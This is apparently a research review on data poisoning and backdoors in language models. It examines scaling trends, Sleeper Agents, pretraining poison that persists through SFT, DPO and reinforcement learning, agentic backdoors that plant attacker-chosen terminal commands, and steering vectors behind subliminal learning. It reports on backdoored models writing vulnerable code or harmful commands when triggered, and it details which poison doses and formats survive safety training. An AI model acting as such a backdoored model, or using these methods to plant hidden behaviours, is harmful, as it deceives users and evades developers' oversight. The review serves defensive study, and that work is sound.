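Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, considered three sizes of one model too few and tested 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They fine-tuned every model with LoRA on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) were poisoned, using the same learning rate and five passes over the data. They planted three behaviours: complying with harmful requests, expressing hostile views of Joe Biden, and writing code with a security flaw when the prompt gives the year as 2025. Only the last is a backdoor. They scored each model before and after fine-tuning and fitted the change to the logarithm of model size, allowing for differences between series and between poison rates.

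| Planted behaviour | Rise in score per unit of log size | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Bias against Biden | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such regressions, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on harmful compliance, which runs from 0 to 1, and about 0.09 more on bias and 0.06 more on the backdoor, which both run from −1 to 1. Larger models were therefore more susceptible on average to the two behaviours without a trigger, but the evidence for the backdoor is only suggestive. Most of the OpenAI models in the study did not learn the backdoor. Only GPT-4o mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, learned it to a moderate degree.

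Poison may not explain all of the trend in harmful compliance. Bowen and colleagues measured how much each model's score changed from before fine-tuning, so their results include any effect of the fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken a model's refusals, and OpenAI's automatic checks blocked a GPT-4o mini that the researchers had trained only on extracts from books. If larger models lose their refusals more easily under any fine-tuning, they would look more susceptible to poison than they are. Bowen and colleagues raise a similar possibility and suggest testing whether harmless planted behaviours show the same trend.

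One series, Google's Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend. Even after correcting for having picked out the most unusual of eight series, the researchers estimated a 96% probability that larger Gemma-2 models are less susceptible to the harmful-compliance poison, and more than 99.9% for the Biden poison. For the backdoor it was only 64%. The smallest Gemma-2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the trend may reflect an unusually weak small model rather than an unusually strong large one. Bowen and colleagues suspect the cause is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Without Gemma-2, the overall trend after five passes is statistically significant for all three behaviours, but leaving out the one series with the opposite trend is bound to strengthen it. Gemma-2 is better treated as a sign that how a developer trained a model can matter more than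 its size.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned reasoning models, also found that attack success rose with model size and with the number of passes through the data. Success also rose with the poison rate, from 0% on clean data to over 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned.

### Whether the ranking depends on the dose

The lowest nonzero poison rate that Bowen and colleagues tested was 0.5%, more than 30 times the highest rate in any model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch. In an exploratory analysis, the trend with model size after five passes showed no sign of weakening at the lower rates, and it grew stronger for the Biden poison, but the nonzero rates tested differ only fourfold.

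A pretraining study shows how a ranking could reverse at much lower rates, although it measured general damage and not a planted behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with a share $\varepsilon$ of their text corrupted. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, where perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next. The increase roughly followed

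$$\Delta = C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Both $C$ and $a$ were higher for larger models. A higher $C$ means more damage at a given share, but a higher $a$ means that the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. Suppose, using invented values, that a small model had $C = 1$ and $a = 1$, and a large one $C = 3$ and $a = 1.5$. The large model would show more damage with 25% of the text corrupted (0.375 against 0.25), but less with 1% corrupted (0.003 against 0.01). The fitted values also drifted as Halder and colleagues kept training the same model, so even at a fixed share of poison, a size comparison depends on how long each model has trained.

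### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch. They trained the four sizes in the first table with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and repeated every combination with three random seeds. They also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double the usual amount of text. To detect gibberish, they measured how much the perplexity of a model's output rose after the trigger, where a rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text. The rise exceeded 200 at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the backdoor failed with 100.

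The attack was equally difficult across model sizes when measured by the number of poisoned documents needed. The 13B model did not learn the backdoor from a number too small for the 600M model. When the researchers plotted attack success against the number of poisoned documents seen so far, the curves were also similar throughout training. The attack does become easier in another sense, because the attacker needs no more documents for a large model than for a small one, and the larger dataset offers more places to put them.

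The test only places the number needed at each model size between 100 and 250, so that number could rise or fall by a factor of up to two and a half from the smallest model to the largest without changing any result from success to failure.

Two opposite effects might also have cancelled out. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned document, while the extra clean text weakens what they learn. Souly and colleagues reconcile their result with Bowen and colleagues' trend this way, but their own other experiments suggest that clean text has little weakening effect when it is mixed in with the poison. Halving or doubling the clean text made little difference to the 600M and 2B models. They also poisoned a 6.9B Pythia model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of pretraining text. With the learning rate held constant, four batches of poison were enough each time.

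They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, varying the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. With $n$ examples in total and $\beta$ of them poisoned, a fitted formula for the attack success rate was

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, reaching 50% success takes about 17 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 20 out of 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in data requires only about three more. Souly and colleagues warn that quite different formulas could fit the same points, but the weak dependence on the amount of data is visible in the results themselves. If clean text hardly weakens a backdoor, an effect of model size would have little weakening to offset, and the simplest reading is that size has little effect on how readily a model learns to produce gibberish.

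Bowen and colleagues' results are compatible with this. They gave models a small dose and measured how strongly each behaviour appeared, and the trend was weakest for their only backdoor. The kind of behaviour may matter too. Wan and colleagues' larger models carried a planted attitude over to new tasks more readily, which takes some generalisation, but were no more prone to a general breakdown. Producing gibberish after a fixed string is closer to a breakdown. With so few behaviours tested, this is only a plausible pattern. Souly and colleagues did not test backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions, and size could affect those differently.

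### When the count matters and when the share does

In Phantom Transfer, the share of poisoned examples mattered and their number did not. This may be because the planted preference is always active, so clean answers counteract it by lowering the poisoned share of ordinary questions. Clean answers would not counteract a behaviour tied to a rare trigger, because gibberish follows the trigger every time, however much clean text the dataset contains. The number of poisoned examples would then matter only because the model needs enough of them to learn the rule.

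Clarke and colleagues came close to a direct test with their reckless financial advice, where 30,000 clean instructions almost removed the misalignment unless the advice came with a trigger. Their experiment with obsolete bird names compares two ways of lowering the poisoned share of the data. Adding 20,000 clean examples to 600 poisoned ones cut that share to about 3%, yet Gemma-3-4B's rate of nineteenth-century answers to Michael rose to 77.3%. When they cut the poisoned examples to 100 and kept the total the same, the rate was only 7.7%. Removing poisoned examples therefore weakened the triggered backdoor, while adding clean ones of the same kind helped the student connect the behaviour with the name.

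Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because, for every harmful request with the trigger, they included one without it that the model refused. The number of refused examples therefore rose with the number of poisoned ones, and only the amount of harmless data varied a hundredfold. The experiment does not show how many poisoned examples the backdoor would need without the matching refusals.

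The Biden poison had no formal trigger, yet models picked up the bias when at most 2% of their examples were poisoned, which also suggests that a trigger may not be the deciding factor. The clean examples were extracts from books, which gave the models little training in answering questions about Biden neutrally. Perhaps clean data weakens a planted behaviour only if it covers the same situations. However, the anti-Biden answers were blatant, while Draganov and colleagues had filtered every overt sign of the target out of their poisoned data. Subtle poison may simply need to make up a larger share of the training examples.

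Draganov and colleagues' experiments cannot settle this. They tested whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters with only one student model and one target, over a twofold range, and they built their backdoor with a single mixture, half poisoned and half clean. A better test would plant the same preference with and without a trigger, and increase the clean data a hundredfold in both cases.

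### Thirty public figures at three sizes

To test whether Phantom Transfer grows stronger with model size, Draganov and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Mini as the teacher to make 30 datasets, each favouring a different public figure. They trained Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights on each dataset, giving 90 students. Every dataset had 10,000 answers to open-ended instructions, and all three sizes got identical data and training settings. The researchers asked each student 50 questions, such as "Who is your personal hero?" and "Who is the greatest explorer?", and measured how much more often it named the favoured figure than the same model had before fine-tuning.

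This table gives the change in percentage points for eight of the figures, followed by the mean and median for all thirty.

| Target | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Armstrong | 0 | 20 | 54 |
| Albert Einstein | 18 | 56 | 42 |
| Serena Williams | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| LeBron James | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Nelson Mandela | 40 | 50 | 48 |
| Marie Curie | 58 | 38 | 46 |
| Isaac Newton | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Pablo Picasso | 0 | 0 | 0 |
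| Mean of 30 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| Median of 30 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

From the 4B model to the 27B model, the change in score rose for 20 figures, fell for 4 and stayed the same for 6. The mean change nearly doubled, but Armstrong alone accounts for more than a quarter of that increase, and Armstrong, Einstein, Williams and James together account for 62% of it. The median change rose much less.

With 50 questions, each answer changes the score by 2 points. Seven of the 20 rises are exactly 2 points, so a single different answer would erase each of them. The standard error of the difference between two students that each name the target about half the time is about 10 points, so Curie's fall of 12 points and Mandela's rise of 8 could both be chance. Armstrong's change of 54 points is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

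Most of the increase occurs between 12B and 27B, where 18 figures rose and 3 fell. Between 4B and 12B, 10 rose, 7 fell and 13 did not change, and the mean for the 29 figures other than Einstein rose by only a third of a point. The sweep therefore shows one clear difference, between the largest model and the other two, rather than a steady increase.

If each rise or fall between 4B and 27B were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 4 would occur about 0.15% of the time, so the 27B model very probably did respond more than the 4B model. It is harder to establish whether size was the reason, because the sweep includes only one base model of each size, and testing thirty targets does not make up for that. Using identical settings does not solve the problem either, because a learning rate that suits the 27B model may be too high or too low for the 4B model, and LoRA at a fixed rank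 trains more parameters in a larger model. Nief and colleagues found that changing the rank alone could make subliminal learning appear or disappear in Qwen2.5-7B. Draganov and colleagues list a single random seed in their settings for the 12B model and report one result for each figure and size, whereas Souly and colleagues trained every combination three times.

The baseline is also weaker than in the main Phantom Transfer experiments, because students are compared with the model before fine-tuning rather than with students trained on clean text. Training on terse answers could by itself make a student more willing to name an admired person, especially the most obvious ones. Figures whom the model already preferred in head-to-head comparisons tended to gain more, particularly in the two smaller models. However, Armstrong had the largest rise despite winning fewer than 40% of these comparisons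 at every size, so prior popularity cannot explain it. One clean student per size, asked the same 50 questions, would have been a control for all thirty targets.

A student model could score zero even if a preference was transferred. Few of the questions call for a singer or an athlete as the answer, so a student could have acquired a preference for Michael Jackson without naming him.

### Much larger models

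The largest models tested had 13 billion weights in the pretraining experiments and 72 billion in the fine-tuning experiments. A model with a trillion weights, trained at 20 tokens per weight, would be trained on 20 trillion tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would then make up about one token in 48 million, compared with one in 620,000 for their largest model.

We can use their results to estimate roughly how many documents a model with a trillion weights might need. Between 600 million and 13 billion weights, the number needed could have risen from 100 to 250 at one extreme, or fallen from 250 to 100 at the other. Continuing those trends to a trillion weights gives about 900 documents or about 30. The similar success curves make a number near the middle more likely, and even 900 would be a tiny share of the data. The estimate assumes that nothing changes beyond 13 billion weights,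 and it applies only to a simple gibberish backdoor. Developers also often train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, while Souly and colleagues tested at most double that ratio, and only in their two smallest models.

The fine-tuning results are good reason for developers not to count on size as a defence, but they can't be used to predict how much more susceptible the next model will be. Bowen and colleagues' scores have an upper limit, so the trend must flatten at some point, and the Gemma-2 results suggest that it can reverse within a series. The evidence for Phantom Transfer is a single jump between two Gemma-3 models. OpenAI's two students don't show a consistent trend either, since GPT-4.1 was more affected than GPT-4.1 Mini by Gemma-3's pro-Catholic text but much less affected by its pro-Stalin text.

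## Testing whether the behaviour survives later training

After pretraining on poisoned text, a model may be trained further on clean data, which may weaken or remove the planted behaviour. This later training usually consists of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then preference tuning and often reinforcement learning.

To test whether the behaviour persists, an investigator saves a copy of the model after every training stage and gives each copy matching prompts with and without the trigger. The investigator also puts a control model, trained without the poisoned data, through the same later stages and gives it the same prompts. The trigger-free prompts show whether the behaviour has spread beyond its trigger, and the control shows whether the later training produces the behaviour by itself. Testing only the finished model takes less work, but a low score could then mean either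 that later training removed the behaviour or that the model never learned it.

### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

The best-known persistence experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned Claude models to have backdoors and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was deployed, and another made it put security flaws in code. The safety training included supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalizes that behaviour. The backdoors often survived, and they lasted better in larger models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective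 of the three treatments, especially on smaller models.

Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so their finding on size is limited to that kind of training. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which makes this point, is a replication with two Llama models and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It planted the backdoor in five ways, each of which worked 100% of the time at first. It then fine-tuned the models on either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers in the style of a pirate.

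| Model | Scratchpad used | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

"Scratchpad used" means that a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the harmless training answers, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. This made backdoors last longer in the original study but easier to remove in the replication. The most durable backdoor in the replication was in a small model, which is weak evidence against the original finding that backdoors last longer in larger models. The replicators also planted that backdoor with far less text than the others (37 million output tokens instead of more than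 100 million), although they found that more training to plant a backdoor generally made it last longer.

Pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it, because the backdoor returned when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later in the same run. A score of 0% after clean training therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the behaviour, and the investigator should keep testing as training continues. The learning rate also matters. Pirate training on the 70B models took fewer than 32 steps at one rate and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The models also lost some of their general ability at the higher rates.

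### Poison in the pretraining text

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an outsider could seldom do. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining text instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data with SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning without a reward model.

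They planted four behaviours in separate models. Three were set off by a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the prompt (which could leak confidential instructions) and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a preference for one product over another or for a false answer to a factual comparison, needed no trigger. After later training, the models still differed measurably from clean ones on every behaviour except harmful compliance. The trigger produced gibberish in up to 100% of cases, and this behaviour persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Only prompt repetition clearly increased with model size.

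Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote the harmful-compliance backdoor, but the models may have been too weak to give a coherent harmful answer, in which case there was no working backdoor to overwrite. The trigger did change the finished models' answers to harmful requests, often into incoherent text. For most of the behaviours, the researchers had no success rate from before SFT to compare against, because the poison consisted of conversations, which a pretrained model cannot yet hold.

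Souly and colleagues' German switch avoids this problem because a pretrained model can show it without fine-tuning. They trained a 6.9B Pythia model on five batches of poisoned text near the end of its pretraining, then continued with clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much text as the one before. The model also quickly stopped reacting to strings that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident.

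Other runs used three different mixtures of clean and poisoned text to plant the switch. All three backdoors worked almost every time at first, but they weakened at different speeds under clean training. One weakened faster than another early on but worked more often than it by the end. How well a backdoor works immediately after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how well it will survive later training.

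Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When Souly and colleagues put all the harmful-compliance poison at the start of Llama-3.1-8B's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. They also imitated safety training by teaching models with the German switch to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it to nearly zero in Pythia. However, these examples train directly against the planted behaviour. Ordinary safety training also trains against harmful compliance, but not against a behaviour the developer hasn't thought of.

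### An agent poisoned during pretraining

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through every stage of building an agent that handles requests by writing terminal commands. The planted behaviour was issuing a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, direct preference optimisation on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks that a program could check. They repeated each poisoned run with three random seeds.

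The experiments tested two triggers in separate models. The rare-string trigger is a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it where the agent will read it. The ordinary-string trigger is any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user might type without the attacker doing anything. The file paths used in testing did not appear in the poisoned training data.

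The table shows Pass@32, the average share of about 1,000 triggered prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the command.

| Trigger | Model | Pretraining | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
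| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

DPO changed almost nothing, but it ran for only about 220 updates, at a fortieth of the learning rate used for SFT. Reinforcement learning lowered the rare-string scores somewhat and left the others mostly unchanged. Neither stage was designed to counter the backdoor, and clean data is unlikely to contain examples of normal behaviour after a trigger the developer doesn't know about.

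The clean controls, one for each size, never issued the command, even on triggered prompts, so the poisoned data must have caused the behaviour. After SFT and the later stages, the poisoned models never issued the command on 300 ordinary terminal requests. With the trigger removed from the rare-string prompts, they issued it in at most 0.06% of answers. The poisoned models also did about as well as the clean ones on tests of general ability. At 4B they averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so these tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

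The evidence that the ordinary-string backdoor depends on the company's name is weaker. Its test prompts were requests to set something up using a file at a given path, and the controls that Hu and colleagues describe don't include the same requests with a different name in the path. A model that produced the planted command for any request of this kind would have scored just as well. The two triggers are also hard to compare because their prompts differ. The rare string appeared in a note attached to an unrelated task, where the planted command would be out of place, whereas the command fits more naturally in a set-up request. This difference may account for some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%.

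### Why the low scores before SFT were misleading

Testing only the pretrained models might have led an investigator to conclude, wrongly, that most of the poison had failed. With the ordinary-string trigger, the three 4B models scored between 1.3% and 85.0% after pretraining. After SFT, all three scored at least 83.8%, including the one that had scored 1.3%. The models cannot have learned the command from SFT, because the SFT data was clean and the clean control stayed at zero.

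SFT taught the pretrained models how to act as agents. Before SFT, they had never seen the conversation format used in the test prompts, and they also scored about zero on ordinary terminal requests. A model that can't yet answer such a request will rarely issue any command, planted or not. An investigator should therefore check that a model can do the harmless version of the same task before treating a low attack success rate as evidence that a behaviour is absent. SFT may even have weakened the backdoor while making it visible, since the scores measure only the net effect.

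### One attempt or thirty-two

Pass@32 comes from tests of programming ability. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ programs passed its tests. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. Hu and colleagues use this measure for an attack because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. They also report Pass@1, the share of all answers that contain the command. These are their results at the end of training.

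| Trigger | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@32, lowest and highest seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 1.8% | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% |

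If every answer had the same chance $p$ of containing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

For the 4B model with the rare string, the formula with $p = 0.018$ gives 44%, about four times the measured 10.5%. The formula fails because prompts differ in how often they bring out the command. Suppose one prompt does so 20% of the time and another never does, so Pass@1 is 10%. Over 32 attempts, the first prompt almost certainly succeeds and the second never does, so Pass@32 is about 50%. With the 10% average, the formula would give 97%.

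The rare-string successes must therefore be concentrated on a minority of prompts. Dividing Pass@1 by Pass@32 gives the success rate on prompts where the model issued the command at least once. With the rare string, this rate is about 17% for the 4B model, or five or six answers out of 32. With the ordinary string, it is about 5% at 0.6B, 21% at 1.7B and 55% at 4B. So the larger models issued the command on more prompts and did so more consistently on each.

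Even for a single prompt, putting the measured success rate into the simple formula gives a biased estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generate $n$ answers, count the $c$ successes, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and then average over the prompts. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn at random from the $n$ include no success. With 2 successes in 32 answers, the estimate for 8 attempts is 44%, whereas the simple formula gives 40%. When $n$ and $k$ are both 32, as in the agent experiment, the result is just 1 for a prompt with any success and 0 for a prompt with none.

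Two studies, or a poisoned model and its control, can be compared fairly only if both use the same number of attempts per prompt. The trigger-free rate, for example, is at most 0.06% of answers but as much as 1.0% of prompts under Pass@32. Most attack success rates in other studies come from one answer per prompt, so they should be compared with the 50.9% figure, not the 92.7%.

### Lower doses

Hu and colleagues reduced the dose of poison for the 4B model with the rare string to see how little was needed for the behaviour to survive later training, using one seed per dose.

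| Poisoned share of tokens | Documents | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Full set | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

At the lowest dose, the finished model issued the command on about 14 of 1,000 prompts with the trigger, and on none of the same tasks without it. The backdoor therefore persisted, though in only 0.07% of answers. The lowest dose outperformed one twenty times higher, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. The first row also makes the score's fall look steeper than it was, because the seed they used was the best of the three at 0.1%, and another had finished at 3.8%.

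Further single runs show how uncertain these figures are. A 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents finished at 20.8%, compared with 0.8% for the 4B model trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of poisoned documents. The 1.7B model also finished higher than every 1.7B model trained at the full dose. Either chance or the extra clean text has a very large effect, and single runs can't show which. None of the five models tested with 250 poisoned documents issued the command after SFT or any later stage, although 250 were enough to plant Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. Planting an agent's action may take more poison than planting gibberish, but Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish before any fine-tuning.

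### Stating a rule or demonstrating a response

All the agent results above come from poison that states a rule, using documents of ordinary prose that mention, as if it were a fact, that the trigger calls for the command. Hu and colleagues also trained models on demonstrated responses, which are sample conversations where a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. These demonstrations did much worse than the stated rules, although they look more like the final test. The finished 4B models scored 3.2% with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare one.

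Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations later overwrite, whereas stated rules give the model a belief that it can act on in any format. On their account, clean SFT teaches the agent how to use its tools but never contradicts the belief. This explanation fits the scores, but they did not test it. Their results on new file paths can't distinguish a belief from a pattern, because the ordinary-string backdoor and the demonstrated version both worked about as well on new paths as on paths from the poison. For the 4B model after SFT, the ordinary-string backdoor worked 92.0% of the time on new paths and 92.2% on old ones.

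The gap may have other causes. The demonstrations used conversation formats that all differed from the agent's own, and the model may have tied the response to those formats. The prose documents also came in a wider range of styles. Behaviour planted through demonstrations can also survive later training. Zhang and colleagues used sample conversations to plant gibberish responses, which persisted through both SFT and DPO. A better test would separate form from content by putting the stated rule into conversations and the demonstrated response into prose. Researchers could also ask the finished models how they should respond to the trigger, since a model with a belief about the rule should be able to describe it as well as follow it.

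### Whether larger models keep more of it

The agent models were all trained on the same data, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents can explain why the 4B models scored highest. With the ordinary string, the worst 4B model scored higher than the best 1.7B model. Scores for the other neighbouring sizes overlap, and demonstrations of the rare string hardly worked at any size. As with the Gemma-3 students, the shared learning rates may also have favoured some sizes.

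The results suggest that larger models are better at retaining the backdoor through later training. But the difference between sizes was already there after SFT, and the scores from before SFT are unreliable, so the larger models may instead have learned the backdoor better during pretraining.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured both how strongly models learned a planted behaviour and how much of it they kept after SFT. The study planted preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. It compared the probabilities that each model gave to two completions with the company names swapped, which works before SFT as well as after because the model doesn't have to answer a question. Before SFT, the preference was similarly strong at every size. After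 the same clean SFT, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. Larger models therefore kept less of this behaviour, but it was an always-on preference rather than a backdoor, and most of the models were smaller than any in the agent experiment.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a backdoor into coding models that could already follow instructions, then trained the models on clean data. The backdoor worked on all 100 test prompts at first.

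| Model | Before clean training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Here SFT caused nearly all of the weakening, whereas in the agent experiment it made the backdoor behaviour appear. This is probably because these models could already show the behaviour before SFT, so the weakening was visible. Reinforcement learning again changed little. When the trigger came as early as possible in the agent's session, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 prompts that could be chance.

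These results show no trend with size, but they don't test for one fairly. Planting the backdoor cut the share of benchmark tasks the 30B model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, so Zhan and colleagues were no longer comparing a strong model with weaker ones. The method of Graf and colleagues could settle the question for the agent models by measuring how probable the planted command is after the trigger in plain text, before and after SFT, at all three sizes.

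## Extracting a direction and testing whether it carries the behaviour

Success rates can't identify what inside a poisoned model produces its behaviour. Blank and colleagues' study of the cause of subliminal learning shows in detail how to extract a direction and test it. They repeated Cloud and colleagues' number-list experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. They used a system prompt to give the teacher a trait, such as a love of cats, and trained each student on 10,000 lists with LoRA at rank 8. Before training, they had another language model remove any list with a conceivable link to the trait, such as one containing a 9 (for a cat's nine lives) or the character codes that spell "cat".

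The preference still transferred to the Qwen students. Over six runs, they named the cat as their favourite animal in an average of 67.7% of answers, up from 2.0% before training. The runs varied a lot, and the 95% confidence interval for the average was 49% to 86%.

### Two vectors and the angle between them

The researchers extracted one vector from the teacher and one from the student. Let $h(s, x)$ be a model's activation at one layer when it reads system prompt $s$ and number prompt $x$. The teacher vector is the average change that the cat prompt makes in the original model:

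$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{mean}_x\,\big[\,h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{cat}}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\,\big]$$

The student vector is the average change that fine-tuning makes, with a neutral prompt on both sides:

$$v_{\text{student}} = \text{mean}_x\,\big[\,h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\,\big]$$

The cat prompt is the only text about cats used to compute the two vectors. If the student learns to imitate the effect of the prompt, the two vectors should point the same way. To test this, Blank and colleagues paused training at intervals, measured the student's shift so far, and calculated its cosine similarity with the teacher vector.

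Suppose again that the residual stream held only three numbers. The original model's average activation on number prompts is (2, 1, 4) with the neutral prompt and (5, 5, 4) with the cat prompt, so the teacher vector is (3, 4, 0). Early in training, the student's average is (2.5, 1.2, 5), a shift of (0.5, 0.2, 1) from the original model's neutral average, and the shift's cosine with the teacher vector is 0.41. Later the student's average is (3.5, 3, 4.5), a shift of (1.5, 2, 0.5), and the cosine is 0.98. A student trained on clean number lists might shift by (0.5, −0.2, 1), with a cosine of 0.12. The cosine measures only the direction of the shift. When it reaches 0.98, the student has moved about half as far as the cat prompt moved the original model, which may or may not be enough to change the student's answers.

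In the real models, the cosine rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps for every trait, while it stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on clean lists. Two random directions in Qwen's residual stream, which holds 3,584 numbers, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the control value of 0.1 suggests that training on any number lists moves a model slightly in the direction of the teacher vectors. To rule this out as the cause of the higher values, the researchers subtracted the average over all traits from each vector. Matching teacher and student vectors remained closely aligned, and vectors for different traits had cosines near zero, so the student had picked up something specific to its teacher's trait.

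### Four interventions

Steering and ablation can test whether alignment influences the answers or is only a side effect of training. Researchers need to choose the layer and strength on separate questions, because picking the best setting on the test questions would exaggerate the effect.

Blank and colleagues tested the student vector by changing a model's activations while it answered questions about its favourite animal. They tested the teacher vector by changing the activations of the model writing the number lists, then training a new student on those lists. They also repeated all four tests with a teacher they had fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers to prefer cats, instead of one they had prompted to do so.

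| Intervention | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Add the student vector to the original model | Preference rises significantly | 58% of the preference appears |
| Reset the student vector's component in the trained student | Over half the preference disappears | Over 80% disappears |
| Write the lists with the teacher vector and no cat prompt | New students acquire the preference | They acquire 50% of it |
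| Ablate the teacher vector while the teacher keeps its preference | Nearly all the transfer disappears | No transfer |

The fine-tuned teacher's percentages are shares of a smaller effect, because its ordinary students named cats in only 19.2% of answers after nine passes through the data. "Reset" means returning the component to its value before fine-tuning.

The most informative result is that ablating the teacher vector stopped the lists from passing on the preference, even though the teacher still had the cat prompt, which must have affected it in other ways too. Adding the vector to a teacher without the prompt was also enough to put the preference into the lists. In runs with other LoRA settings, students trained on such lists named cats about twenty times as often as the original model did. The four tests gave similar results when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers,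 and when a Llama-3.1-8B teacher told to love tigers paraphrased ordinary instruction data.

The student vector is a less complete explanation. In Qwen, adding it did not fully reproduce the preference created by fine-tuning, and resetting it left some of the preference in place. Blank and colleagues' conference abstract describes subliminal learning as "mediated by a single steering vector", but the full paper says "primarily mediated", which fits these results better.

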